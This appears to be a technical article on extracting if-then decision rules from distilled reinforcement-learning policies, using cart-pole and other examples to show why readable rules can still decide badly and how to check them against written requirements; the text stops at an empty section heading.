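# Testing and Verifying Decision Rules Extracted from a Distilled Policy

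## How if-then rules are extracted from a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to control a system, such as a robot, a heat pump or a character in a video game. Training produces a *policy*, a function that gives an action for every state of the system. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its weights. One way around this is to fit a decision tree to the network's decisions. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, so each path through it is an if-then rule. People can inspect these rules, and software can check them much faster than it can check a network. The rules may still make bad decisions, and where they go wrong depends a lot on how they were extracted.

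### The cart-pole task

One toy problem illustrates most of the vocabulary. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The *state* is the situation at one moment, described here by four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω (positive means to the right). The *action* is a push of fixed force to the left or right, and the controller cannot choose to do nothing.

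*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) used a version for its safety checks in which each run, or *episode*, starts with all four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode fails when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans more than 0.2094 radians (about 12 degrees). Until then, every step earns a reward of one point, and the episode stops after 500 steps at the latest. The *return* is the total reward collected in one episode, so here it equals the number of steps survived, up to a maximum of 500.

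Two further functions measure how good a situation is. The *value function* V(s) is the average return from state s onward if the system follows the policy. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the average return if the system first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. So V(s) − Q(s, a) is the average return lost by taking one wrong action a in state s.

Suppose a good policy would last another 400 steps, so V is 400. If the pole is nearly upright and barely moving, one push the wrong way does little harm because the policy corrects it straight afterwards, and Q for that push might be 398. If the pole is close to the limit and still tipping, the right push saves it, but the wrong one ends the episode almost at once, so Q for the wrong push is about 2.

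### Why copying recorded decisions fails

*Distillation* means fitting a simpler model, here a tree, to the decisions of the trained network, called the *teacher*. The obvious method is behaviour cloning, which records the teacher's action in each state it visits and fits a tree to these state-action pairs. This treats control as if it were ordinary classification.

Unlike in ordinary classification, though, a wrong answer on the cart affects the next input. A good teacher keeps the pole close to vertical, so the recordings contain few other angles. The tree is an imperfect copy, so sooner or later it pushes the wrong way and the pole tips to an angle that isn't in the recordings. The tree's action there is more or less an accident of where its thresholds fell, so it is likely to make another mistake, which tips the pole further.

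*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the copy errs with probability ε on the states the teacher visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. If errors did not lead to further errors, the figure would be Tε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 500 steps, the two figures are 250 in the worst case and 0.5. Some problems do reach this quadratic growth, but a system that tolerates small errors will do considerably better.

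Their algorithm, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), changes whose states go into the data. In the first round the teacher controls the system and a tree learns from the recording, as before. In the second round the tree controls the system. The teacher no longer steers, but for every state that comes up it supplies the action it would have taken. The new pairs join the old ones, and the next tree learns from the whole collection. After some number of rounds one keeps the tree that did best in validation. The awkward pole angles now get into the data because an earlier tree blundered into them, and each comes with the teacher's answer attached. (All this presupposes a teacher that will answer for any state at any time. With a network that costs next to nothing. With a human expert it might be the most expensive part.)

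DAgger's guarantee has the form uTε, where ε is now the error on states that the learner visits. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T instead of quadratically. But u can be as large as T when one wrong action loses the episode, which makes the bound quadratic again.

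Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled roughly 40,000 small policies from existing teachers. On average, behavioral cloning did worse than DAgger both on classic control tasks such as cart-pole and on simulated robots. The averages combine trees with linear formulas and small networks, so they don't show how large the gap is for trees alone.

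### VIPER, step by step

Plain DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. A small tree has few branches and can use them on states where the choice of action barely matters, so it can match the teacher almost everywhere and still earn a poor return. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), which adds a step to direct branches towards states where the choice matters more. Researchers still compare new methods with VIPER, as in *DiPRL* (2026), a paper on learning program-like policies. Each round of VIPER works as follows.

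1. Run a fixed number of episodes with the tree from the previous round. In the first round, run them with the teacher.
2. Label every state visited with the teacher's action.
3. Add these pairs to the pool from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, picking each state with probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V and Q are the teacher's.
5. Fit a tree to the drawn set with CART.

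After the last round, cross-validation picks the best of all the trees. For a controller that plays the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

CART, which dates from 1984, is the standard tree-fitting algorithm. It starts with all samples in one group, tries thresholds on every variable, and keeps the split that leaves the two sides purest. Then it does the same to each side. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of samples labelled with action k. A group split evenly between two actions scores 0.5, a nine-to-one split scores 0.18, and a group with only one action scores 0. CART counts samples, so a state that appears many times in the group counts that many times when CART chooses thresholds. The weight in step 4 therefore affects the tree without any change to CART.

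In the earlier made-up numbers, the calm state has weight 400 − 398 = 2 and the tipping state has weight 400 − 2 = 398. Each occurrence of the tipping state in the pool is therefore 199 times as likely to be drawn as an occurrence of the calm state.

Using the same weight, a *critical state* can be defined as one where w(s) is large compared with V(s), so a wrong action loses much of the future reward or leads to failure. Bastani and colleagues use the term for the extreme case, in which departing from the teacher's action forfeits all later reward, and their example is also a falling pole. There is no natural line between the extreme case and a harmless state, so whoever tests a tree has to choose a cut-off.

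The weight has some blind spots that matter for testing:

- It looks at the worst action available, not at the one the tree would take. With two actions these are the same mistake. With six, a single terrible option makes a state look critical even if no sane tree would choose it.
- Q assumes that the teacher takes over after the error. In reality the tree stays in control, and an error that the teacher could undo may be fatal for a cruder policy.
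- The weight only multiplies what is already in the pool. A critical state that no episode ever reached has no samples, and any multiple of zero is zero.

Many teachers are trained with policy-gradient methods, which produce action probabilities but no Q-function. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the action probability. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the margin between the two highest action scores, and describes this as an approximation. Both weights reflect how strongly the network favors one action rather than how much reward depends on the choice, so a state can get a large weight even when the choice of action there has no effect on reward.

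In Pong, VIPER produced much smaller trees than plain DAgger for the same score. Its tree used 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger, and 127 nodes for a score of 20 out of 21, compared with 3,459. Bastani and colleagues say this is likely because VIPER prioritizes critical states. They also proved safety properties of some finished trees, but this was a separate step, and extraction itself does not guarantee safety. Even the DAgger-style bound on return requires a convex loss, which trees lack, so for trees the procedure is a heuristic that tends to work.

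### A tree with five nodes

*Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents a cart-pole policy as a five-node tree with two tests and three leaves. If the angle θ is at most −0.014, the policy pushes left. Otherwise, if the angular velocity ω is at most −0.201, it also pushes left. In all other cases it pushes right. The policy reads the state every 0.02 seconds and keeps the push constant between readings.

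Each path from the root to a leaf gives one *leaf rule*. Since every test compares a single variable with a single number, it cuts the state space with a flat wall at right angles to one axis, and what remains after a series of such cuts is a box, possibly with open sides:

| Leaf rule | x and v | θ (radians) | ω (radians per second) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | θ ≤ −0.014 | any | left |
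| 2 | any | θ > −0.014 | ω ≤ −0.201 | left |
| 3 | any | θ > −0.014 | ω > −0.201 | right |

The boxes do not overlap and together they fill the whole space, so exactly one rule applies in any state whatever.

The rules mostly make physical sense. Rule 1 covers a pole leaning left by more than about 0.8 degrees, and moves the cart back under it. Rule 2 covers a pole that is upright or leaning right but swinging left at more than 11.5 degrees per second, and pushes the cart left to brake the swing. Rule 3 covers every other case, including a pole that stands perfectly still, and pushes the cart right. Although the task is symmetric, rule 2 has no mirror image, so a pole that leans slightly left and is swinging fast to the right gets a push to the left, which speeds up the swing. Even so, when Schilling and colleagues simulated the tree for two seconds from the corners of the start region and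 from 100 random starts, the angle appeared to stay within 0.06 radians of vertical.

This tree was edited by hand after extraction. Schilling and colleagues trained a network by deep Q-learning, which supplies a Q-function, and ran VIPER on it. They then removed redundant nodes, because VIPER had produced balanced trees with more branches than the decisions needed. For instance, if both leaves under a test carry the same action, the test can be deleted without changing any decision. For a quadrotor drone, they instead cloned 500 recorded decisions and got a tree of 177 nodes.

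### How large extracted trees get

A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests, and each leaf gives one rule, so the number of rules is about half the number of nodes. Five nodes is near the bottom of the range of tree sizes studied. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distilled trees with 3 to 31 tests. Kohler and colleagues tried 4 to 128 nodes across their tasks. König and colleagues used VIPER to extract 21 cart-pole trees, with caps ranging from 2 to 128 leaves. *DiPRL* limits its VIPER trees to depth 6, which allows at most 64 rules.

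The number of rules grows quickly on harder tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed 1,024 leaves, but on a simulated running robot the tree still collected only 5,023 points, compared with its teacher's 8,898. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) works with states of 50 numbers, and its trees have about 1,800 leaves per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. At depth 20, a single rule can have twenty conditions, and 4,200 such rules are too many for a person to check by eye.

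Pruning helps on easy tasks. Ringer and Tokic cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. Their method removes the nodes that test runs visit least, but it has to re-measure the reward after each cut because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. This would happen if a critical state seldom comes up and has its own small branch.

### What remains to be tested

Even the five-node tree raises three doubts, one of which concerns input error. If the true angle is −0.015 but the sensor reports −0.013, a slow-moving pole gets a push to the right instead of the left. The open questions are how large an input error can be before the action changes, and whether that change does any harm.

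Another question is whether the rules choose well in critical states, the few where a mistake loses the episode. Neither test in the rules uses the cart's position, so if the pole is upright and steady, the rules push a cart rolling right at x = 2.3 further right, even though the limit is at 2.4.

The extracted rules also cover states unlike any in the data used to learn the tree. Rule 3 has no upper limit on θ, so its output is "push right" both for a pole leaning one degree to the right and for a pole lying flat. The rule alone does not show whether this output reflects what the teacher did in such states or only where the last threshold fell.

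## Why rules that read well can still decide badly

The cart-pole tree takes less than a minute to read, and reading it turned up two oddities: rule 2 has no mirror image, and no rule tests the cart's position. It is much harder to see whether either omission does any harm. A readable tree can go wrong in several unrelated ways, most of which don't show in the text of the rules.

### One wrong action in a hundred

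An obvious first check on an extracted tree is its *fidelity*, the share of sampled states in which it chooses the same action as the teacher. Bastani and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which the worse of two policies has the higher fidelity. Their version is general, but it is easier to follow with specific numbers.

One example is a corridor of 199 cells, numbered from −99 to 99. The agent starts each episode in cell 0, has at most 300 steps, and can move left, right or down. A prize of 300 points lies below cell −98, the only cell from which the agent can step down. The right-hand end, cell 99, holds a prize of 299.5 points, and the left-hand end, cell −99, holds nothing. The episode ends early if the agent reaches a prize, steps off the left-hand end, or tries an action that its cell does not allow.

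The teacher walks 98 cells to the left, steps down and collects 300. Now take two policies that are as readable as a policy can be, since each consists of a single rule with no conditions:

| Policy | Agreement with the teacher, in cells visited | Return | Return lost, divided by the 300-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 99 of 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 | 0.0017 |

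"Always left" matches the teacher in every cell except −98, where it continues left instead of stepping down and loses all 300 points. "Always right" differs from the teacher in every cell until the last, where right is the only action allowed, yet it finishes only half a point short. In a longer corridor, the fidelity of "always left" can get arbitrarily close to 100%, but its return stays at zero.

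The last column is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the episode, where a is the policy's action, divided by the limit of 300 steps, even though both episodes end after 100. Bastani and colleagues prove that this figure, multiplied by the step limit, equals the gap between the policy's return and the teacher's. For "always right", the sum is 0.5, all from the move into cell 99. The first 98 wrong moves add nothing because the teacher could still turn round and fetch the 300 points in time. For "always left", the single wrong move adds 300. By their theorem, the same reversal occurs in a corridor of any length.

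VIPER's sampling weight would not help here. It depends on the worst available action. In every cell between the two ends, that is a forbidden action, which loses 300 points by ending the episode. Cell −98 therefore gets the same weight as its neighbours.

The reversal also occurs outside constructed examples. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, recorded trained networks playing several games and fitted simple models to the recordings. In one game, LunarLander, the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. With a teacher network trained by deep Q-learning, a decision tree matched the teacher in 78.0% of states. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the action with the highest sum, matched it in 73.0%. But the tree achieved 45.6% of the teacher's return, and the regression achieved 198.4%.

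A copy that scores almost twice as much as the original also shows that the original was not very good, so agreement with it was a doubtful goal. Similarly, Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree averaged 233 points, while its teacher averaged 149. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. Their teacher for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so the extracted tree is a single leaf, which is as easy to read as a tree can be, and it has perfect fidelity.

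### Rules with open sides

Suppose someone distils a greenhouse controller into a decision tree with one test. If the temperature is at most 24 °C, the roof vents stay shut, and otherwise they open. The recorded temperatures run from 12 °C to 31 °C but include none between 22 °C and 26 °C, so the fitting program put the threshold halfway between those two values. A threshold of 23 °C or 25 °C would have matched the data just as well.

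The decision tree's rule for opening the greenhouse vents was correct for every temperature in the recordings, but the teacher policy was never queried at 70 °C or −40 °C. If a heater catches fire and the sensor reads 70 °C, the tree opens the vents and gives the fire more air. If a cable breaks and the sensor reports −40 °C all afternoon, the vents stay shut and the plants overheat.

The tree gives no warning with either action. Its closest equivalent to a confidence score is the share of a leaf's training samples that are labeled with the leaf's action. If all 4,000 samples above the threshold were labeled "open", the score is 100% at both 27 °C and 70 °C, because every state in a leaf gets the same score.

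Such open-ended rules are common because short paths have too few tests to close a box. A box in a space of n variables has 2n sides, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and each test on the path to a leaf sets at most one of them. The cart-pole task has four variables, so a rule needs at least eight tests to close its box, but no path in the five-node tree has more than two. In the multi-agent trees mentioned earlier, states have 50 variables and paths have up to 20 tests, so at least 80 of the 100 sides of every box are open. Some variables have natural limits (a switch is either on or off), which close a few of these sides. Still, making a tree shallower makes it easier to read but leaves its rules less able to exclude states outside the region that the data covered.

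The teacher network also produces an action for every input, and its action at 70 °C might be no better than the tree's. But few people would look at a network's weights and assume that they hold at any temperature. They could more easily assume this of "above 24 °C, open the vents", because it sounds like a rule a gardener wrote.

### Three rules over five hundred steps

No rule in the five-node tree tests the cart's position or velocity, but this doesn't mean that the cart will eventually roll off the track. The pushes that balance the pole also move the cart back and forth, and these movements could cancel out. A steady pole doesn't show that the cart is safe, either.

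A fraction of a degree of average lean can decide whether an episode earns full marks. Suppose the pole leans to one side by a small angle θ̄ on average as it wobbles. To stay under it, the cart must accelerate towards that side at about gθ̄, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, it travels ½gθ̄t² in t seconds. An episode of 500 steps of 0.02 seconds lasts ten seconds. If the track's units are metres, an average lean of 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees, carries the cart roughly 2.4 metres in that time, to the edge of the track. Half that lean carries it only halfway to the edge, and the episode earns full marks.

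None of the rules specifies the average lean. It depends on how long each rule stays in force before another takes over, which in turn depends on the masses, the strength of the push and the 0.02 seconds between readings. The threshold at −0.014 is only weak evidence of a slight lean to the left. The two-second simulation by Schilling and colleagues was too short to show the cart drifting, because at an average lean of 0.005 radians it moves only about ten centimetres in that time.

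Testing a policy therefore requires running it together with the system in a *closed loop*, where each action changes the next state and the next state determines the next action. Even then, the result depends on what the run measures. Bastani and colleagues extracted a cart-pole tree that got the best possible score by keeping the pole up for all 200 steps of its episodes. They then tried to prove that the tree was *stable*, meaning that from any start close enough to the goal the system settles there, with the pole upright and everything at rest. Neither the tree nor its teacher was stable. The reward only required that the pole not fall, so a policy that sways forever gets the same reward as one that comes to rest. A good score can also hide failures. Cart-pole trees with high average returns can fail from some starts, and a tree that played a toy version of Pong perfectly in test games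 could still miss the ball.

### What disappears when a tree gets shorter

A tree can sometimes be shortened without changing what the policy does, for example by deleting the redundant tests from the cart-pole tree. Any further shortening changes the policy's action in some states, and the usual criteria tend to make those changes in states with little data.

Ringer and Tokic compared three such methods on ten teachers for control tasks and simulated robots. One caps the depth of the tree, another turns a node into a leaf once nearly all its samples carry the same action, and the third, their own, removes the least-visited nodes first. For each shortened tree, they recorded the average return and the number of leaves, which they used as a stand-in for readability.

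The pruning method accepts a cut only if the average return stays above a floor. In each round, the floor allows a loss equal to a fixed percentage of the original return, but it never drops below an absolute minimum. Suppose a cart-pole tree always survives 500 steps, and the allowed loss is 2%, or ten points, per round. One small branch handles a rare swing that occurs in one episode out of 50, and without this branch such an episode ends at step 100. Removing the branch lowers the return by 400 points in those episodes, or eight points on average, so the method accepts the cut even though the tree now drops the pole in 2% of episodes. The next round measures the allowed loss from the new, lower average, so the method could remove another branch of this kind too.

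The figures here are invented, and Ringer and Tokic report no separate test of rare or critical states that would show whether something similar happened in their trees. But one of their results looks suspicious. On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, a tree with 32 leaves averaged 206 points with a standard deviation of 91, while a tree with 31 leaves averaged 168 with a standard deviation of 157. A handful of crashes among many good landings would lower the average and widen the spread in this way. The change could also be partly noise, since the average rose to 182 at 30 leaves. A count of crashes could help distinguish these explanations, which the average and standard deviation alone cannot do.

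Sometimes a tree is shortened only for display. Qian and colleagues print their trees to a depth of three so that people can read them, and state that all their scores come from the full trees. One printed leaf for Ms. Pac-Man covers 76,141 recorded states and carries action 7. The teacher chose action 7 in 75,899 of these states and other actions in the remaining 242. The full tree may well have branches for those 242 states, but the printed tree doesn't show them. The leaf's Gini index is about 0.006, which is almost pure, so a method that prunes by purity would also stop there. If a ghost was about to catch the player in some of those 242 states, they are the ones a reviewer would most want to see.

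### How well people spot a bad rule

All this would matter less if people who read a model reliably noticed its mistakes. Experiments give little reason to think they do, though few of them use decision-tree policies.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments, with 3,800 participants across four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. In the first experiment, the formula used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the formula was presented.

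Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. More troublingly, people who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

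A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. The difference between clear and black-box models disappeared in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model. It returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared for participants who got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible coefficients overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual input. A linear price formula is very different from a control policy, but in both this study and the greenhouse example at 70 °C, the reader can fail to notice an unusual input.

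Reviewing a set of rules differs from using a single prediction because the reviewer has to think of everything the rules permit. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants saw a grid-world game of capture the flag and a set of constraints on the blue team's movements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. They had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win. The constraints came as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

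On average, participants got 13.6 of 30 cases right, or 45%. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time could expect 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were mostly right about valid constraints and mostly wrong about constraints that allowed the blue team to lose, which a safety review is meant to catch. The decision-tree format made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

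In *STL*, a follow-up with almost the same title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two groups had to construct runs of the game before answering. They needed three winning runs to call a specification valid, or one losing run to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software also rejected any run that broke the specification.

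| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Runs required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Runs required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and the figures leave out eight people who gave up. When a specification was invalid, the participants who got it wrong were more likely than the others to have built runs that satisfied it. These runs were legitimate examples of winning, but finding more of them could not rule out a way to lose. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then looking for a way it could.

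The percentages from both experiments don't carry over directly to trees that choose actions, because people were judging constraints on a robot's plans. Studies of decision-tree policies have mostly not tested whether people can tell good actions from bad ones. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a survey of 19 AI experts, who looked at four kinds of policy for Pong and picked the one they found most interpretable. The instructions told them that they did not have to read the policies carefully. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people states from Ms. Pac-Man together with a tree, and asked which action the tree would take and how much they trusted it. Someone can trace a path through the tree correctly even if it ends in an action that loses the game. Participants could hardly have judged the action, because the tree's tests compare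 unnamed image features with thresholds ("feature 13 is at most 0.81").

Kohler and colleagues used no human participants and instead measured how long a policy takes to compute an action and how many bytes its program occupies. Both are sensible proxies for the effort of reading a policy, and a small neural network can score better than a large tree on program size. Neither measures whether a reader would catch a mistake.

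### Faults that reading has exposed

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the experiment, did best at finding the weak point of the apartment formula. They saw from the coefficients that extra bathrooms would push the price up without limit, so they made up the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike their participants, they were looking for a failure and had as much time as they wanted.

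*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) describes a Pong agent that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle along with the ball, so the paddle's height is almost as good a guide as the ball itself, and the agent's score did not reveal the problem. Inspection did, because the agent bases its decisions on named objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball, and people can check which of them a decision depends on. Kohler and colleagues cite this work when they list detecting misaligned policies among the practical uses of interpretability.

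The habit could have gone unnoticed for a long time in a policy that uses raw pixels. When a rule has "opponent's paddle" in its condition, anybody who knows how Pong works can see the habit and think to test it with a game against an opponent whose paddle stands still.

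## Stating what a reasonable decision is and checking each rule against it

Following the opponent's paddle is a fault only if the agent has to beat opponents other than the one it trained with. Whether a decision is "reasonable" depends on what the agent has to do, so software cannot check it until somebody writes a *requirement*, a precise statement of what the rules must or must not do. Checking a tree against a requirement can be very easy, but it is harder to find the right requirements.

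### Kinds of requirement

The simplest requirements forbid an action in some region of the state space. In Kohler and colleagues' example from LunarLander, a lander close to the ground should not push itself downwards. To check this, they would use a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, to look for a state below a given height in which the policy pushes the lander towards the ground. If the solver finds one, the lander might crash. If no such state exists, the policy meets the requirement everywhere below that height.

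Other requirements restrict which way a decision may change when the state changes. For example, if a room gets colder and nothing else changes, the controller must not heat it less. Such a requirement is useful when people know which way the heating should change but not the right amount. A single decision can't violate it, because it applies to a pair of decisions made in two different states.

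Requirements can also cover whole runs:

- **Staying in a safe set.** A cart-pole example in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) keeps the pole's angle below a chosen bound and the cart within one unit of the centre at every step, with no time limit.
- **Reaching a goal in time.** In *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), a car with a weak engine has to get to the top of a hill within a fixed number of steps, from any start in a given interval.
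- **Keeping a failure probability below a limit.** A heating controller might have to keep the chance of an uncomfortable room below 5%, whatever the weather does.

These three depend on how the system moves as well as on the tree, so the rules alone cannot settle them.

### Who writes them, and for which states

Requirements have to come from people who know the system. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 requirements for a steel mill that thins a hot slab in several passes. Its controllers are short Python programs written by a language model, not distilled trees, but most of the requirements would suit a tree too.

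Three of the requirements concern safety. The thickness reduction in a pass must not be negative, exceed the mill's limit for one pass, or take the slab below its target thickness. Three others specify the direction of a response. For example, a higher rolling force should lead to a lower speed. Three more require each output to respond in some way to the inputs it should depend on, yet 92 of the 174 programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. The last two require that the same input always gives the same output and that small input changes cause no sudden jumps. Almost any decision tree violates the last requirement, because its action changes abruptly at a threshold.

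A requirement also needs an *operating range*, the set of states in which it must hold. Siboni and colleagues set a range for each of the ten inputs, including 5 to 110 mm for slab thickness and 20 to 50 mm for the limit per pass. Their checks cover only those ranges. When they later tried a limit per pass of 60 mm, some of the programs crashed.

A range taken from the training data would be too narrow, because the open-sided rules are most doubtful beyond that data. A range that is too wide produces violations in states that can't occur, which someone then has to review. For a controller like the greenhouse one, a sensible starting range is everything the sensor can report, including the −40 °C reading from a broken cable.

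### Checking one leaf at a time

If a requirement concerns single decisions and applies in a box-shaped region, the check is a short procedure:

1. Follow the path from the root to a leaf and collect its tests. For each variable, keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. This gives the leaf's box.
2. Write the requirement's region as a box too, and cut it down to the operating range.
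3. Intersect the two boxes, again keeping the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound for each variable. If these leave no possible value for some variable, the boxes do not overlap and the rule can't break the requirement.
4. If they do overlap, compare the leaf's action with the requirement.
5. If the requirement forbids the action, report the overlap. Every state in it is a *counterexample*, a concrete state that violates the requirement.

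A region made of several boxes needs one pass per box. Even for the multi-agent trees with 4,200 leaves and 50 variables, one pass takes 210,000 interval comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

Some requirements concern the direction of a response, such as that heating must not decrease as the room gets colder. Checking them means comparing pairs of leaves. Two leaves break the heating requirement if their boxes overlap in every variable other than room temperature and the leaf with less heating can apply at a lower temperature than the other. A tree with 1,646 leaves has about 1.4 million pairs, which is still manageable. For programs, Siboni and colleagues make two symbolic copies of the program, give them the same inputs except for one, and use the solver Z3 to search for values that put the outputs in the wrong order.

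None of these steps uses a model of the system, so nobody needs to know the cart's mass or what happens after a push. The result holds for every state in the range. But without a model, the check can't show whether the closed loop ever enters a state where the tree violates a requirement, or whether a series of individually acceptable decisions makes a good run. A tree could meet every requirement on single pushes and still let the cart drift off the track over ten seconds.

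### Two requirements for the cart-pole tree

The five-node tree from Schilling and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. Consider two requirements that sound sensible:

- **Requirement A:** if the pole leans right by at least 0.1 radians and is not swinging back (θ ≥ 0.1 and ω ≥ 0), push right.
- **Requirement B:** if the cart is near the right-hand edge and moving right (x ≥ 2.2 and v > 0), do not push right.

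| Leaf rule | Action | Overlap with A's region | Overlap with B's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: θ ≤ −0.014 | left | none, because of θ | x ≥ 2.2, v > 0, θ ≤ −0.014: left is allowed |
| 2: θ > −0.014, ω ≤ −0.201 | left | none, because of ω | x ≥ 2.2, v > 0, θ > −0.014, ω ≤ −0.201: left is allowed |
| 3: θ > −0.014, ω > −0.201 | right | the whole region: right is correct | x ≥ 2.2, v > 0, θ > −0.014, ω > −0.201: **right is forbidden** |

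The tree meets A but violates B. One counterexample is the case noted earlier, a cart rolling right at x = 2.3 with the pole upright and still. No rule tests the cart's position or velocity, so any rule that pushes right was bound to violate B.

But no tree could meet both requirements. Suppose the cart is at x = 2.3 and moving right, and the pole leans right by 0.12 radians and is still tipping. A requires a push to the right and B forbids it. The only other action is a push to the left, which violates A, so one of the requirements has to change. You can find this conflict without looking at the tree by intersecting the regions where A and B apply, which overlap wherever x ≥ 2.2, v > 0, θ ≥ 0.1 and ω ≥ 0. Every pair of requirements is worth testing this way before checking any rules.

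One repair is to apply B only where A does not. The tree still fails this weaker version because the counterexample with the upright pole remains. There may also be no good push left in the disputed states, in which case the useful requirement is that the cart never enters them.

B also has a fault that checking intersections will not reveal. Pushing the cart left tips an upright pole to the right, and the cart then has to go right to catch it. To slow a cart that is rolling right, a controller therefore first has to push it right, so that the pole tips left, and then push left to catch the pole. The push that B forbids may be the correct way to start braking. Simulating both pushes from the counterexample, with a competent controller taking over afterwards, would help show whether the rule or the requirement is wrong.

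### Gaps and conflicts in a list of rules

The leaf rules of an intact tree can't clash in this way, because exactly one applies in any state. This is no longer guaranteed once somebody copies the rules into a list and edits them.

Suppose an engineer changes the angle in rule 1 from −0.014 to −0.02 and leaves the other two rules alone. No rule then applies between those two angles, so the controller has no action. If the engineer changes the angle to 0 instead, rules 1 and 3 both apply to a slow-moving pole between −0.014 and 0, and they push in opposite directions. In the tree, the three rules share one threshold, so the same edit would change all three. Shortening a rule can also create a conflict. Without its condition on ω, rule 2 pushes left in every state where rule 3 pushes right.

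Many programs apply the first matching rule in a list. This hides conflicts between rules, because their order decides the action. Someone who later sorts the list can change the policy without noticing.

Software engineers call a set of rules *complete* if it covers every possible input, and *consistent* if it never requires two incompatible outputs for the same input. Intersecting every pair of box-shaped rules that have different actions is enough to find the conflicts. Finding gaps takes more work because they depend on the whole list, so a solver has to look for a state outside all the boxes. The checker also has to handle the arithmetic in the conditions. If it treats "θ ≤ −0.02" and "θ > 0.1" as unrelated labels that could both be true, it will report impossible conflicts, which make the real ones easy to miss.

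This kind of checking is much older than distilled policies. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw) describes a technique that automatically finds missing cases and nondeterminism (more than one possible outcome) in tables of software requirements. Engineers have used such tables for the space shuttle and for the shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear power station, according to *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* (Menghi, Balai and colleagues, 2024).

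Menghi and colleagues give the example of a table for a car's speed. One row adds the throttle value to the speed whenever the throttle is positive. Another requires the speed to drop below 160 km/h if it was just at 160. If the driver presses the pedal at exactly 160, both rows apply and no speed satisfies both, much like A and B at the edge of the track. The table also has a gap, since no row applies when the throttle is at zero and the speed is anything other than 160.

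These rows refer to the previous speed, so the check has to cover sequences of inputs, which makes it much harder. No algorithm can settle every such case. On 160 tables with a two-hour limit, Menghi and colleagues' tool could decide completeness and detect inconsistent tables, but it could not confirm that a table was consistent. Leaf rules that depend only on the current state avoid this problem.

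### Heating rules that left cold rooms cold

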